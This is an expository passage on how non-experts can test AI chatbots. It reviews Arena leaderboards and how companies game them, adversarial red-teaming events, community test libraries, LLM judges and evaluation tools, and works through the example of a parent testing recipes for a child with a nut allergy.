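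Zilinskas and colleagues found that the adjusted ranking did not match external benchmarks any better than the unadjusted one, and they recommend publishing both. Adjusting may remove real differences in quality, since bold text can make an answer easier to use and a longer answer may be more complete. Votes carry some information about ability. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a small arena with 795 votes, ratings of ten models had a correlation of 0.73 with their benchmark results. The longer answer also won more often as the gap in length grew, from 57% of the time when the lengths were similar to 81% when one answer was more than 6.7 times as long.

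Arena's visitors can vote for an answer without checking it, and most who ask for a macaron recipe have no reason to care about almond flour. A high rank is decent evidence that visitors like a model's answers to the things they ask, and the parent may well share their taste in clear instructions. But it is almost no evidence that the model will keep nuts out of a recipe when the parent asks it to.

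### Judges who become harder to please

Sometimes a whole crowd's standards change together. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that did not change over that period. In 14 pairs of models that were often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair.

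New arrivals alone can't explain this, because the same voters became harsher too. However, Chen and colleagues identify voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people. The rise also remained after they controlled for the prompts' language, content and difficulty, although the data did not include the prompts themselves. They conclude that people's standards rose as better models appeared.

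Adding voters would not have removed this error, because nearly everyone's standard moved in the same direction. The shift affected comparisons between models much less. In 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.9 percentage points a month. When users say a chatbot "used to be better", it may be the users who have changed, although the bugs that Anthropic found in 2025 show that such complaints can also be right.

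Chen and colleagues partly corrected for this by estimating each month's change in harshness from votes on other models and subtracting it from the votes on the model being studied. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A parent who scores recipes for clarity could do something similar by mixing a few saved replies from last year into each new batch and marking them all without looking at the dates. If the old replies now get lower marks, the parent's standard has changed.

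### Private testing on Arena

A company that wants a high rank can enter several versions of a model under anonymous labels and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Even if all the versions are equally good, their scores differ by chance, and the highest score probably overstates how good the model is. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them.

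LMArena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They pointed out that the two copies' margins of error overlap, that any company may test several versions, and that a simulated gain of 100 points depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions vary. They estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in.

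Simple arithmetic supports a figure of about that size. After 3,000 votes against similar models, a score has a standard error of roughly 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high on average. The overlap in the margins of error doesn't answer the complaint that companies can pick the version that scored highest by luck. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, because several of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, and LMArena was defending its own leaderboard.

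New votes remove the luck, but a company still gains an advantage by choosing the version that Arena's voters like best. This isn't necessarily a fault if the company releases that version, because its users get a model that voters preferred. In April 2025, however, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one the public could download. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized for human preference. LMArena then added the public version.

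Companies can also train on what Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, using Arena data for 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts, the copies beat a rival model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. Their scores fell slightly on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. LMArena objected that an LLM judge scored ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show how human voters would have responded. The objection is fair and limits what the experiment shows about the size of the effect, but the lack of gain on MMLU still suggests that the copies got better at the kinds of questions people ask on Arena rather than more capable in general.

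*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), which sets out Arena's rules as of April 30, still allows companies to test several private versions and receive the results privately. If a company later releases a version it tested privately, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and removes a model if the released version differs from the one visitors tested before release. These rules address lucky scores and switched models, but they don't require every version's score to be published, which was Singh and colleagues' first recommendation.

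Outsiders need the data to check the ranking. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, but under the 2026 rules Arena promises to share only portions of its data. Arena has also started selling detailed evaluations to businesses, including some of the AI companies it ranks, and Constantin reports annualized revenue of $100 million.

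### Writing inputs to make a system fail

In adversarial writing, people try to write inputs that a system gets wrong, and the organizers keep the ones that succeed. Facebook's AI researchers launched Dynabench, a platform for this, in 2020. A contributor wrote an example, such as a film review that a person would call positive, and saw at once whether the model gave the same answer (Kiela et al., *Dynabench*, 2021). Other people then checked the examples where the model's answer differed.

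The acceptance rule greatly affects how many tests count. In *Adversarial NLI* (2020), a forerunner of Dynabench, Nie and colleagues asked paid crowd workers to fool models that decide whether one statement follows from another. In the first round, workers thought they had succeeded in about 30% of attempts, but other people confirmed success in only about 18% of all attempts. In the third round, against a stronger model, the figures were about 17% and 9%. Without the check, about half of the model "failures" in that round would have been cases where the writer was wrong or the right answer was debatable.

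The largest public exercise of this kind took place in 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. About 2,200 people, including invited community college students, each had 50 minutes to make chatbots built on eight language models break rules, reveal hidden information or state falsehoods. Judges accepted roughly 15% of more than 17,000 conversations as successful. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority held a follow-up exercise in which participants from nine countries looked for cultural bias in several Asian languages. It published the results in 2025.

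As with the students' attempts on the shopping assistant, none of these percentages is a failure rate for ordinary use. But pooling works very well for showing that a failure exists. One person who knows a regional insult or an unusual almond dish can contribute a case that everyone else would have missed, and the others can't outvote it. Self-selection also does less harm here. Still, areas that no participant thinks to try remain untested, and a list of accepted failures doesn't show what they are.

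### Libraries of tests

Arena voters record a preference, while contributors to an authored library such as CIP's platform Weval write down what a good answer must contain. Other people can then read, criticize and rerun their tests. Weval's tests, called "blueprints", contain prompts and a rubric (a list of criteria for the answers). A parent's blueprint might ask for a macaron recipe for a child with a tree-nut allergy and require that the recipe contain no almond flour. Weval sends the prompts to many popular models and relies largely on LLM judges to apply the criteria.

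*Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), argues for such a library. A company in San Francisco can't test its model for every clinic in Mumbai or classroom in Montana. Doctors and teachers there already know what goes wrong, but they lack a way to turn that knowledge into tests. According to CIP, companies may dismiss one doctor's test as an edge case, but they can less easily ignore hundreds that reveal the same weakness.

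Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) and local groups tested chatbots on practical questions about voting. CIP's *Democracy and AI* reports that most models gave generic, irrelevant replies, often even when the prompt supplied local context.

Pooling hundreds of tests offsets the flaws in individual tests only if those flaws have different causes. If all the tests use the same LLM judges, a judge's error can appear in every one of them. CIP warns that individual LLM judges are fragile and prone to bias, and recommends checking them against evidence and using several models. Combining the tests into an overall leaderboard also makes the ranking depend on which communities had the time and interest to write tests.

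Twenty medical professionals reviewed the questions for one test, on maternal and reproductive health in three Indian languages. For another, on political bias, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria, and CIP reports more than 70% agreement across the groups on what counts as bias. Agreement on the definition matters for construct validity, since a definition from one side would not persuade the other, but it doesn't show that the judges apply the 107 criteria correctly.

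CIP also reports that its tests influenced how companies tuned and released models. This shows that companies found the tests useful, but not that the scores are right. CIP also has ties to companies whose models it may test. Its partners include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft Research, and Google's charitable arm helps fund it. A more direct check of the scores would be to have doctors who did not help write the test mark a sample of the answers, and compare their marks with Weval's.

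Large-scale human marking is possible but expensive. For Samiksha, a related project in India, CIP worked with Microsoft Research and Karya, a company that pays people across the country for small digital tasks. Workers helped write more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and made over 100,000 evaluations. That is about four evaluations per question, so if several models answered each question, many answers may have had only one or two readers.

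Researchers have pooled tests in a similar way. More than 80 contributors from 31 institutions built CALAMITA, a benchmark for Italian described in *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (Nissim, Croce and colleagues, 2025). They designed and documented 22 challenges with 95 subtasks, which a central system then ran on four models. Most contributors were researchers, but journalists, publishers and public officials also took part. They wanted material originally written in Italian because translated benchmarks miss much of what is hard about a language.

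CALAMITA's division of labor suits non-experts better than its membership suggests. A person who knows which Italian sentences are ambiguous doesn't also have to know how to configure four models, and every task runs under controlled settings. A mistake in the common system can affect many tasks at once, but it is easier to find and fix than 22 different mistakes made by 22 teams. Nissim and colleagues also let each task keep its own measure and avoid declaring an overall winner, so a reader interested in summarization doesn't have to rely on an average that includes code generation.

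### Common rules for people who know the subject

People who know a subject can also judge answers by the same rules. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They marked about 3,000 answers in 14 languages for qualities such as accuracy and sourcing, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

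Covering so many languages guards against mistaking one country's problem for a general one. But the headline figure combines different kinds of problems. Significant sourcing problems affected 31% of answers and major accuracy problems affected 20%, and the accuracy figure is the relevant one for someone who only wants to know whether the answers are true. The judges are also all journalists, and they have a stake in the results because the assistants draw on broadcasters' reporting and compete for their audience. If journalists are stricter about attribution than other readers, adding more journalists won't reveal it.

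Shared rules are harder to write when people disagree about the standard. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) worked with 27 people: ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. In hour-long workshops, participants looked at images of objects important to their community, or listened to descriptions of the images, and said which ones could represent the object in public. The researchers turned the participants' reasons into rubrics of yes-or-no criteria, and an image passes only if it meets every criterion.

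The participants contributed knowledge that a language model lacked. When Johnson and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write a rubric for a braille notetaker, a device for reading and writing by touch, the rubric required a visual display. Participants also made choices that facts alone could not settle. Real notetakers may have an ordinary keyboard or a braille one, but blind participants preferred images with the braille keyboard because it better represents their tactile culture.

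Participants disagreed on 33% of the images. The researchers left out heavily contested criteria, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. The resulting rubrics matched the majority's view on over 80% of the workshop images, though this was a lenient check because the same views had shaped the rubrics. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that dropping disputed criteria can favor the dominant view. If parents writing an allergy test disagreed about pine nuts and left them out, the test would pass recipes that could harm a child who is allergic to them. The parents could instead keep the pine nut criterion and report results with and without it.

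The researchers then had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 50 new images of each object and compared its verdicts with a team member's. The last column shows what the agreement would have been if GPT-4o had failed every image.

| Object | Passed by a person | Passed by GPT-4o | Agreement | Agreement if every image fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
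| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o's agreement was 78% to 88%, but it did better than failing every image automatically only for the guide cane. It was especially poor at judging shapes and arrangements, such as whether braille dots form valid characters, and participants considered many of these features highly important. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may judge such details better. Still, a community can get bad scores from a good rubric, so it should check the AI judge separately on images that should pass and images that should fail.

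Experts may also lose their influence over a test as the work goes on. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a university team building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. The first author spent 12 weeks with the team, which invited teaching experts, most of whom knew little about AI, to improve a draft rubric for an LLM judge. Several had trouble remembering that they were judging the criteria and not the chatbot. The experts couldn't change a criterion and immediately see how the judge's scores changed, and they made mostly minor edits.

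The team next asked experts to score full conversations, but this proved too tedious. The developers took over the scoring, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how an expert would judge, so part of the "expert" standard was the developers' idea of what experts would say. They also adjusted the LLM judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the experts' and their own.

The developers also tended to treat a criterion as unimportant if nearly every answer got a perfect score on it. This makes sense for comparing two models, but it removes results that a user needs to support a claim about safety. For example, "contains no almonds" would count as unimportant if both chatbots nearly always met it.

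This was one team at one university, so other teams may keep their experts more involved. The experts suggested seeing the criteria before the workshop and editing them while watching the scores change. A parents' group could also ask its dietitian to mark a small random sample of replies whenever it changes the judge or the rubric. Marking 20 recipes is much less tedious than marking them all, and it would show the group whether its scores still reflect the dietitian's judgment.

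## Tools for writing, running and scoring a personal test

Parents who pool their tests can share the work, but a parent working alone has to write the requests, send them, save the replies, mark them and interpret the marks. Software can now do much of this. However, researchers have mostly studied it with programmers and people who already evaluate AI systems, so it is less clear whether it would help a non-expert produce a more valid test.

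### Stating the claim and choosing the items

A tool can prompt the parent to write down what they want to conclude. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides a checklist of 45 questions for people who use LLM judges. Some of the questions suit any test, such as what you are trying to evaluate, what counts as desirable behavior, and what harm a wrong result could cause. The checklist comes from a review of research on measurement and evaluation. It reflects expert advice and is not evidence that answering the questions improves a test.

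An AI assistant can tailor such questions to the test. *ChainBuddy* (2024) introduces an assistant that takes a short description of a test, shows the user a few follow-up questions and then drafts the test. Twelve people tried it, ten of whom had a background in computer science or engineering. Six of the 12 thought the questions made the process better organized. One said they sometimes know exactly what they want but don't put it all in the prompt. For the recipe test, a useful question would be whether the family mentions the allergy every time, because the answer determines which requests belong in the test.

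The best source of items is the family's old chats, but the tools help least with collecting them. Someone has to export the chats, find the recipe requests and draw a sample. A language model can list the requests, but it shouldn't choose among them, because it might favor the unusual ones. A spreadsheet's random-number function can pick the sample instead. The argument for using old chats comes from sampling theory, since none of the studies in this section tested whether items from a user's own history lead to better conclusions.

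A language model can also suggest dishes the family has never asked for, much as AI suggestions gave students new ideas for making a shopping assistant fail. The parent should keep these dishes in a separate list and leave them out when calculating the failure rate.

### Running the requests

Software is much better at sending requests. *ChainForge* (Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) describes a free visual tool of the same name, released in 2023. The user writes a request with a blank for the dish and supplies a list of dishes. ChainForge fills in the blank, sends every combination to one or more models as many times as the user wants, and shows the replies side by side. With 40 dishes, four wordings and three runs, the parent would get 480 replies from each model. They could then add a scoring rule and plot the results.

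The researchers watched 21 people from an American university use ChainForge for 75 minutes, first on a set task and then on an idea of their own. Ten participants came from computing, seven from other sciences and engineering, and four from education, medicine or design. Two had no programming experience, and another had never used a text-generating model, so the study probably included a few non-experts. The study had no comparison group.

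About half the participants, especially those with little experience, only tried a few prompts and read the answers. Experience didn't always help, though. An expert programmer who had done research on image models built a test with a scoring rule and a plot, then sent only one prompt. ChainForge makes it easy to send hundreds of requests, but the user still has to think of situations worth testing. A researcher was present to help each participant, so someone working alone would probably find the tool harder to use.

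The set task also shows that such a tool can't settle which model is best. Participants all read the same rewritten emails from three models and had to choose the best model. Eight chose PaLM 2, seven chose GPT-4 and six chose Claude 2. One participant praised PaLM 2 for its long emails, and another rejected it for the same reason.

The best evidence that an assistant can make tests more systematic comes from a study of ChainBuddy, which works inside ChainForge. Each of the 12 participants built one test with the assistant and one without it, to find the best prompt for a task such as making emails sound more professional. Experts who did not know which tests were assisted rated the assisted ones higher. All but one of the assisted tests compared at least two prompts, but only a third of the unaided tests did. However, the experts were partly rating the assistant's own work, and a test that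 compares two prompts can still have poor items and a poor scoring rule.

In a separate check, experts reviewed 27 tests that the assistant had built from short descriptions and rated them 4.1 out of 5 on average. The most common problem was scoring, which affected 14 tests. Some criteria for LLM judges were too vague, and some fixed checks were so strict that a change in formatting could cause a failure.

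Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, can now build the whole test. In July 2026 the programmer Simon Willison released smevals, a small testing tool developed with the research lab Prime Radiant. The user tells a coding agent to read the tool's instructions and then describes the test they want. According to Willison (2026), the agent produces a folder of files that lists the tasks, the models and settings to test, and the checks. Running the tasks and grading the answers are separate steps, so a user who changes a check can grade the saved answers again. Willison reports no user study. The tool runs from a command line, which many non-experts have never used, but the agent can run the commands for them.

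Users still have to check that a test measures what it claims to. Willison built a test of how well models write haikus. It uses two prompts, and its results page describes it as testing whether a model can reply with exactly three non-empty lines. A three-line shopping list would pass. This is fine for demonstrating software, but an agent could give a non-expert a test with the same problem, along with a professional-looking leaderboard.

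### How reading answers changes the scoring rule

Writing a good scoring rule before seeing any answers is hard. Shankar and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Who Validates the Validators?* using a tool called EvalGen. A language model first suggests yes-or-no criteria, which the user can edit. The model then writes several possible checks for each criterion, as short programs or as instructions for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of answers as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with the user's marks.

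Nine people from industry thought aloud while using EvalGen to check a model's lists of the well-known people and organizations mentioned in tweets. All of them could code and had built products with language models, so the study did not test non-experts. It also had no comparison group. Five participants changed their criteria as they marked the lists, which the researchers call criteria drift.

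Participants' criteria drifted in two ways. They added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and they reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two participants required every item in a list to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require it of only most items. One of them also marked some answers as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks. Although marking requires criteria, participants had to mark some answers to work out what theirs were.

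Drift can make a test better or worse. A parent who sees frangipane in a recipe, looks it up and adds it to the list of almond products has improved the rule. The test gets worse if the parent decides that shop-bought pesto must be all right because it keeps appearing in the chatbot's recipes.

The parent can handle this by first marking a practice batch, revising the rule as needed, and then settling on a final version before marking the real test. If they change the rule again, they should re-mark everything. One participant in the EvalGen study said everyone should be required to look at 20 or more examples before starting. The researchers did not test whether a practice batch solves the problem, and they doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because a new kind of answer can always raise a new question.

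Shankar and colleagues also compared EvalGen with SPADE, a system that chooses criteria without human help. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves and gave it only 16 marked answers per task. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones, compared with 49% for SPADE's nine checks, and both systems wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On 84 sets of notes from medical conversations, both caught 33% of the bad ones and wrongly failed 10% of the good ones. Human input therefore improved accuracy on one of the two tasks. Even EvalGen's better result implies a shrink factor of only 0.34, so a real difference of 30 points between two chatbots would show up as about 10.

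### Checking an AI judge

A fixed check always gives the same result for the same output, and a user who can read the code can see what it does. It works well for word counts, formats and lists of forbidden ingredients. An LLM judge can handle wording that nobody anticipated, such as "a generous handful of filberts", but it is harder to inspect. Participants in the EvalGen study wanted both kinds of check and found the LLM judges harder to trust.

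In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers adopted LLM judges before establishing that the judges were valid. They cite evidence that judges often apply their own interpretation of a criterion and confuse one criterion with another. They also point out that agreement with human marks is only as meaningful as the marks themselves.

That second point is serious for a lay user. Suppose the parent passes a cake covered in marzipan, and one candidate judge correctly flags it. A tool that selects judges by their agreement with the parent would count the flag as an error and might choose a judge that also misses marzipan. To prevent this, a dietitian should label the recipes used to choose or validate the judge.

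IBM's EvalAssist shows the user's expected verdict next to the judge's actual verdict. It also runs each judgment twice, with the options in a different order the second time, and warns the user if the verdict changes (Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues, *EvalAssist*, 2025). Of the more than 700 people at IBM who had used it, some wrote criteria that fitted a single example too closely, while others wrote vague ones whose meaning depended on the judge.

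*Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) reports on 15 employees, all experienced in evaluating models, who used EvalAssist. The study compared two ways of using the tool, rating single answers and choosing between pairs, so it doesn't show whether people do better with the tool than without it. When participants rated single answers, 37% of their revisions made a criterion more specific and 18% switched to a different judge model. If users have only a few answers to check and switch judges until one agrees with them, that judge may agree by luck.

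A judge's mistakes are easier to find when it explains its verdict on each part of an answer. *Evalet* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that splits an answer into passages and shows a separate verdict for each. In a recipe, the parent might see that the judge had marked "200 g frangipane" as safe, instead of a single pass for the whole dish.

Ten people who had all worked on projects with language models tried both kinds of display on horror stories and advertisements. In 15 minutes, they listed an average of 3.4 problems with the judge's verdicts when they saw verdicts for each passage, 48% more than the 2.3 they listed when they saw one score for each answer. With ten participants, this is only modest evidence. When participants tried to correct the judge, seeing verdicts for each passage made their corrections succeed more often for the advertisements (77% compared with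 73%) but less often for the horror stories (25% compared with 38%).

*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to studying non-experts. In their tool, Attune, a language model compares texts in pairs and derives scoring criteria and rules from the comparisons. The user can correct a text's score by dragging the text to a different score, edit a rule, or type a request for changes. Eight people used it on work like their own: an emergency surgeon, a real estate attorney, a healthcare compliance specialist, three teaching assistants and two AI specialists. The first three were probably non-experts in AI but experts in their subjects. Participants rated the quality of the scores 4.0 out of 5 on average, but the study had no comparison group.

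In a separate technical comparison, the researchers gave the same information to Attune and to software that automatically improves a judge's instructions. Attune matched the experts' scores more often in every case. In one test with 86 simulated emergency patients, both received one example per score level, and Attune matched the experts 63% of the time, compared with 46% for the other software. The examples came from the experts' own scores, so this comparison doesn't show what happens when a user's corrections are wrong.

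The eight participants each labeled between three and eight texts, and Attune used these labels to show how well its scores matched the user's. Even if Attune's scores matched all eight labels, they could disagree with that user's on up to 31% of other texts. Participants also tended to label texts whose scores they disagreed with and then adjust the tool. A match with those labels afterwards shows that the adjustments worked, but is only weak evidence of how well the tool scores texts the user hasn't read. To validate a judge, the parent needs labeled answers that weren't used to adjust it.

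Attune also lets users set how many texts should receive each score. This suits an employer with a fixed number of interview places, but in a test of how often a chatbot fails, setting those numbers would decide the result in advance. The surgeon, the attorney and the compliance specialist all objected to using it this way in sensitive fields, although they thought it could help with exploring the data.

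### Rewording the judge's instructions

A judge's verdicts can also depend on the wording of its instructions. Hua and colleagues varied the requests sent to the models being tested, while Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, varied the judge's instructions. They took existing instructions and produced four rewordings of each, which people rated as asking for much the same evaluation. For example, one version asked whether a response was understandable, and another asked whether it was clear and easy to comprehend. Five models served as judges on 12 datasets.

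Rewording the judge's instructions sometimes changed which model came first. When a judge scored four models' answers to reading comprehension questions for correctness, the models' positions changed in 43% of comparisons between wordings. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and a Qwen model anywhere from first to last. On one set of everyday dialogues, the ranking never changed. With 100 answers per ranking, models of similar quality can easily swap places, so the 43% may partly reflect how close the four models were. If rewording the judge's instructions erases one chatbot's lead over another, the parent should treat the result as a tie.

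Yes-or-no questions produced more consistent verdicts than rating scales. The original wording agreed with the majority of the five wordings in 94.7% of cases for yes-or-no questions, but in only 44% for scales, partly because the five wordings often had no majority. High agreement can be misleading, though, when nearly every answer passes. Two judges that each passed 95% of recipes at random, without checking for nuts, would agree about 90% of the time. Once Subasic and colleagues corrected for chance, agreement on yes-or-no questions was only about 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement.

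They recommend using several wordings and taking the verdict that more than half of them produce. On three datasets, these verdicts correlated with human ratings at 0.55 to 0.63, compared with 0.54 or 0.55 for a simple average. However, this method drops answers without a majority verdict, which are probably the hard ones. When the researchers used the average for those answers instead of dropping them, the method beat simple averaging on only one dataset. A parent might get more from several wordings by using them to choose which recipes to check by hand, starting with those whose verdicts differ.

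### Uncertainty, versions and privacy

EvalGen shows users what share of bad answers its checks caught, and Attune shows how often its scores match the user's labels. Users can't tell from these figures alone how large the error could be with 16 or eight labels. A coding agent can easily add a margin of error and correct a failure rate for the judge's mistakes. None of these studies tested whether users draw more careful conclusions when they see a margin of error.

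Tools can also record what the user tested. smevals stores the model and settings with each set of answers, and the checklist in *LLJ Cards* includes the judge's version and the date of access. The parent needs this information for both the chatbot and the judge, because a change in either one can change the score. The parent should also save the original replies, because a model's name won't reveal every change. The three changes that made Claude Code worse were all in the software around the model.

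ChainForge and smevals usually send requests directly to a model, whereas the family uses an app that may store the child's allergy and add its own instructions. To test the app, the parent has to send the requests through it and copy the replies into a scoring tool. EvalAssist, Evalet and Attune accept text from other sources.

The parent may want to keep the items private because they contain a child's medical information. A company could also train a model on published test questions, and a high score might then only show that the model had memorized them. Keeping the test in a folder at home avoids publishing it, unlike adding it to a shared library such as Weval. The company that runs the chatbot still receives every request, and if the judge is another company's model, that company receives them too. Running the judge on the parent's own computer avoids sending them to that second company.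 Arawjo and colleagues interviewed two consultants who had adapted ChainForge to work with a German AI provider, partly because of data protection rules.

### The recipe test from start to finish

The parent starts with their written claim that this chatbot leaves tree nuts out of the family's usual kinds of dinner when the request mentions the allergy. They decide in advance to stop checking ingredients only if they have good evidence that fewer than one recipe in 100 contains nuts, and to keep checking if there is even one confirmed failure. They know that 40 items can't provide that evidence, but the test can show whether the chatbot is clearly not good enough.

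The parent uses a language model to list 200 dinner requests from the family's old chats and a spreadsheet to pick 40 at random. They keep the original wording, including typos, and add the allergy to any request that doesn't mention it. They send each request once, in a new chat in the app the family uses, and save the replies with the date and the model's name.

A coding agent then builds a scoring rule with two parts. A fixed check compares the ingredient list with the clinic's list of foods to avoid and with other terms that indicate them, such as marzipan and praline. It ignores the rest of the reply, so the phrase "contains no nuts" doesn't cause a failure. An LLM judge gives a yes-or-no answer on whether any ingredient is, or commonly contains, a nut on the clinic's list. The rule flags a recipe if either part does. The parent adjusts both parts on a practice batch and then makes no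 further changes.

To measure the rule's accuracy, the parent asks a dietitian to label 30 other recipes from the same chatbot. The dietitian selects ten with nuts, many of them hidden, and 20 without. The rule flags eight of the ten with nuts and one of the 20 without, so its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.95.

On the real test, the rule flags six of the 40 recipes, or 15%. Correcting for its errors gives (0.15 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.75, or about 13%. Each number in this calculation is uncertain:

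| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes flagged | 15% (6 of 40) | 7% to 29% |
| Sensitivity | 80% (8 of 10) | 49% to 94% |
| Specificity | 95% (19 of 20) | 76% to 99% |
| Corrected failure rate | 13% | roughly 0% to 32% |

The standard error of the corrected rate is 9.7 percentage points with only 30 labels, and would be 7.5 if the parent knew the sensitivity and specificity exactly. Most of the difference comes from uncertainty about the specificity. If the specificity were 85%, the rule would flag 15% of nut-free recipes, and all six flags could be false alarms. Labeling more nut-free recipes would therefore reduce the error more than labeling more recipes with nuts. The interval assumes that the nuts in the dietitian's ten recipes are about as hard to spot as those in the family's dinners.

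The parent can resolve much of this uncertainty by having the dietitian check the six flagged recipes. If the estimates are right, about four of the six contain nuts, and the rule has missed about one more among the other 34. Suppose the dietitian confirms four. With four failures in 40 recipes, the low end of the 95% interval for the failure rate is 4%, which is far above the parent's limit. The parent keeps checking every recipe and adds the four dishes to a list of recipes to read especially carefully.

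If the rule had flagged none of the 40 recipes, the parent would still have had to keep checking, because with a sensitivity of 80% the failure rate could be as high as about 9%. Automatic scoring also saves little time on a test this small, since the parent could compare 40 ingredient lists with the clinic's list in an evening. It would help more if they repeated the test whenever the chatbot changed, or expanded it to several hundred recipes.

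### What the tools cover

The table matches the main threats to a personal test with the tool features that address them.

| Threat | Tool feature | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is vague or too broad | Follow-up questions or a checklist | Weak: half of 12 mostly technical users found the questions helpful |
| The items differ from real requests | Importing old requests and drawing at random | Strong in theory, but untested with users |
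| The user overlooks important cases | Suggested inputs | Moderate for giving users ideas, weaker for finding more real failures |
| The test has too few items or runs | Sending many requests automatically | Strong in theory, but about half of ChainForge's users never got that far |
| The user's criteria drift | Saving answers and grading them again | Researchers observed the drift, but did not test this remedy |
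| The judge makes mistakes | Comparison with labeled answers, or a verdict on each part | Modest: ten technical users found more mistakes but were not clearly better at correcting them |
| The judge's wording changes the result | Several wordings of the instructions | Good for showing the problem, mixed for the remedy |
| The result looks too certain | Margins of error and corrected rates | Strong in theory, but untested with users |
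| The model or its settings change | Saved versions, settings and replies | Reliable as a record, but can miss changes to the app |
| The items become public | Local files and a local judge | Untested, and the chatbot's company still sees the requests |
| The user doesn't know the right answer | No tool supplies this | Needs an expert or a trustworthy reference |
| The user must decide how much risk to accept | No tool supplies this | Needs the user's own judgment, with expert advice where safety is at stake |
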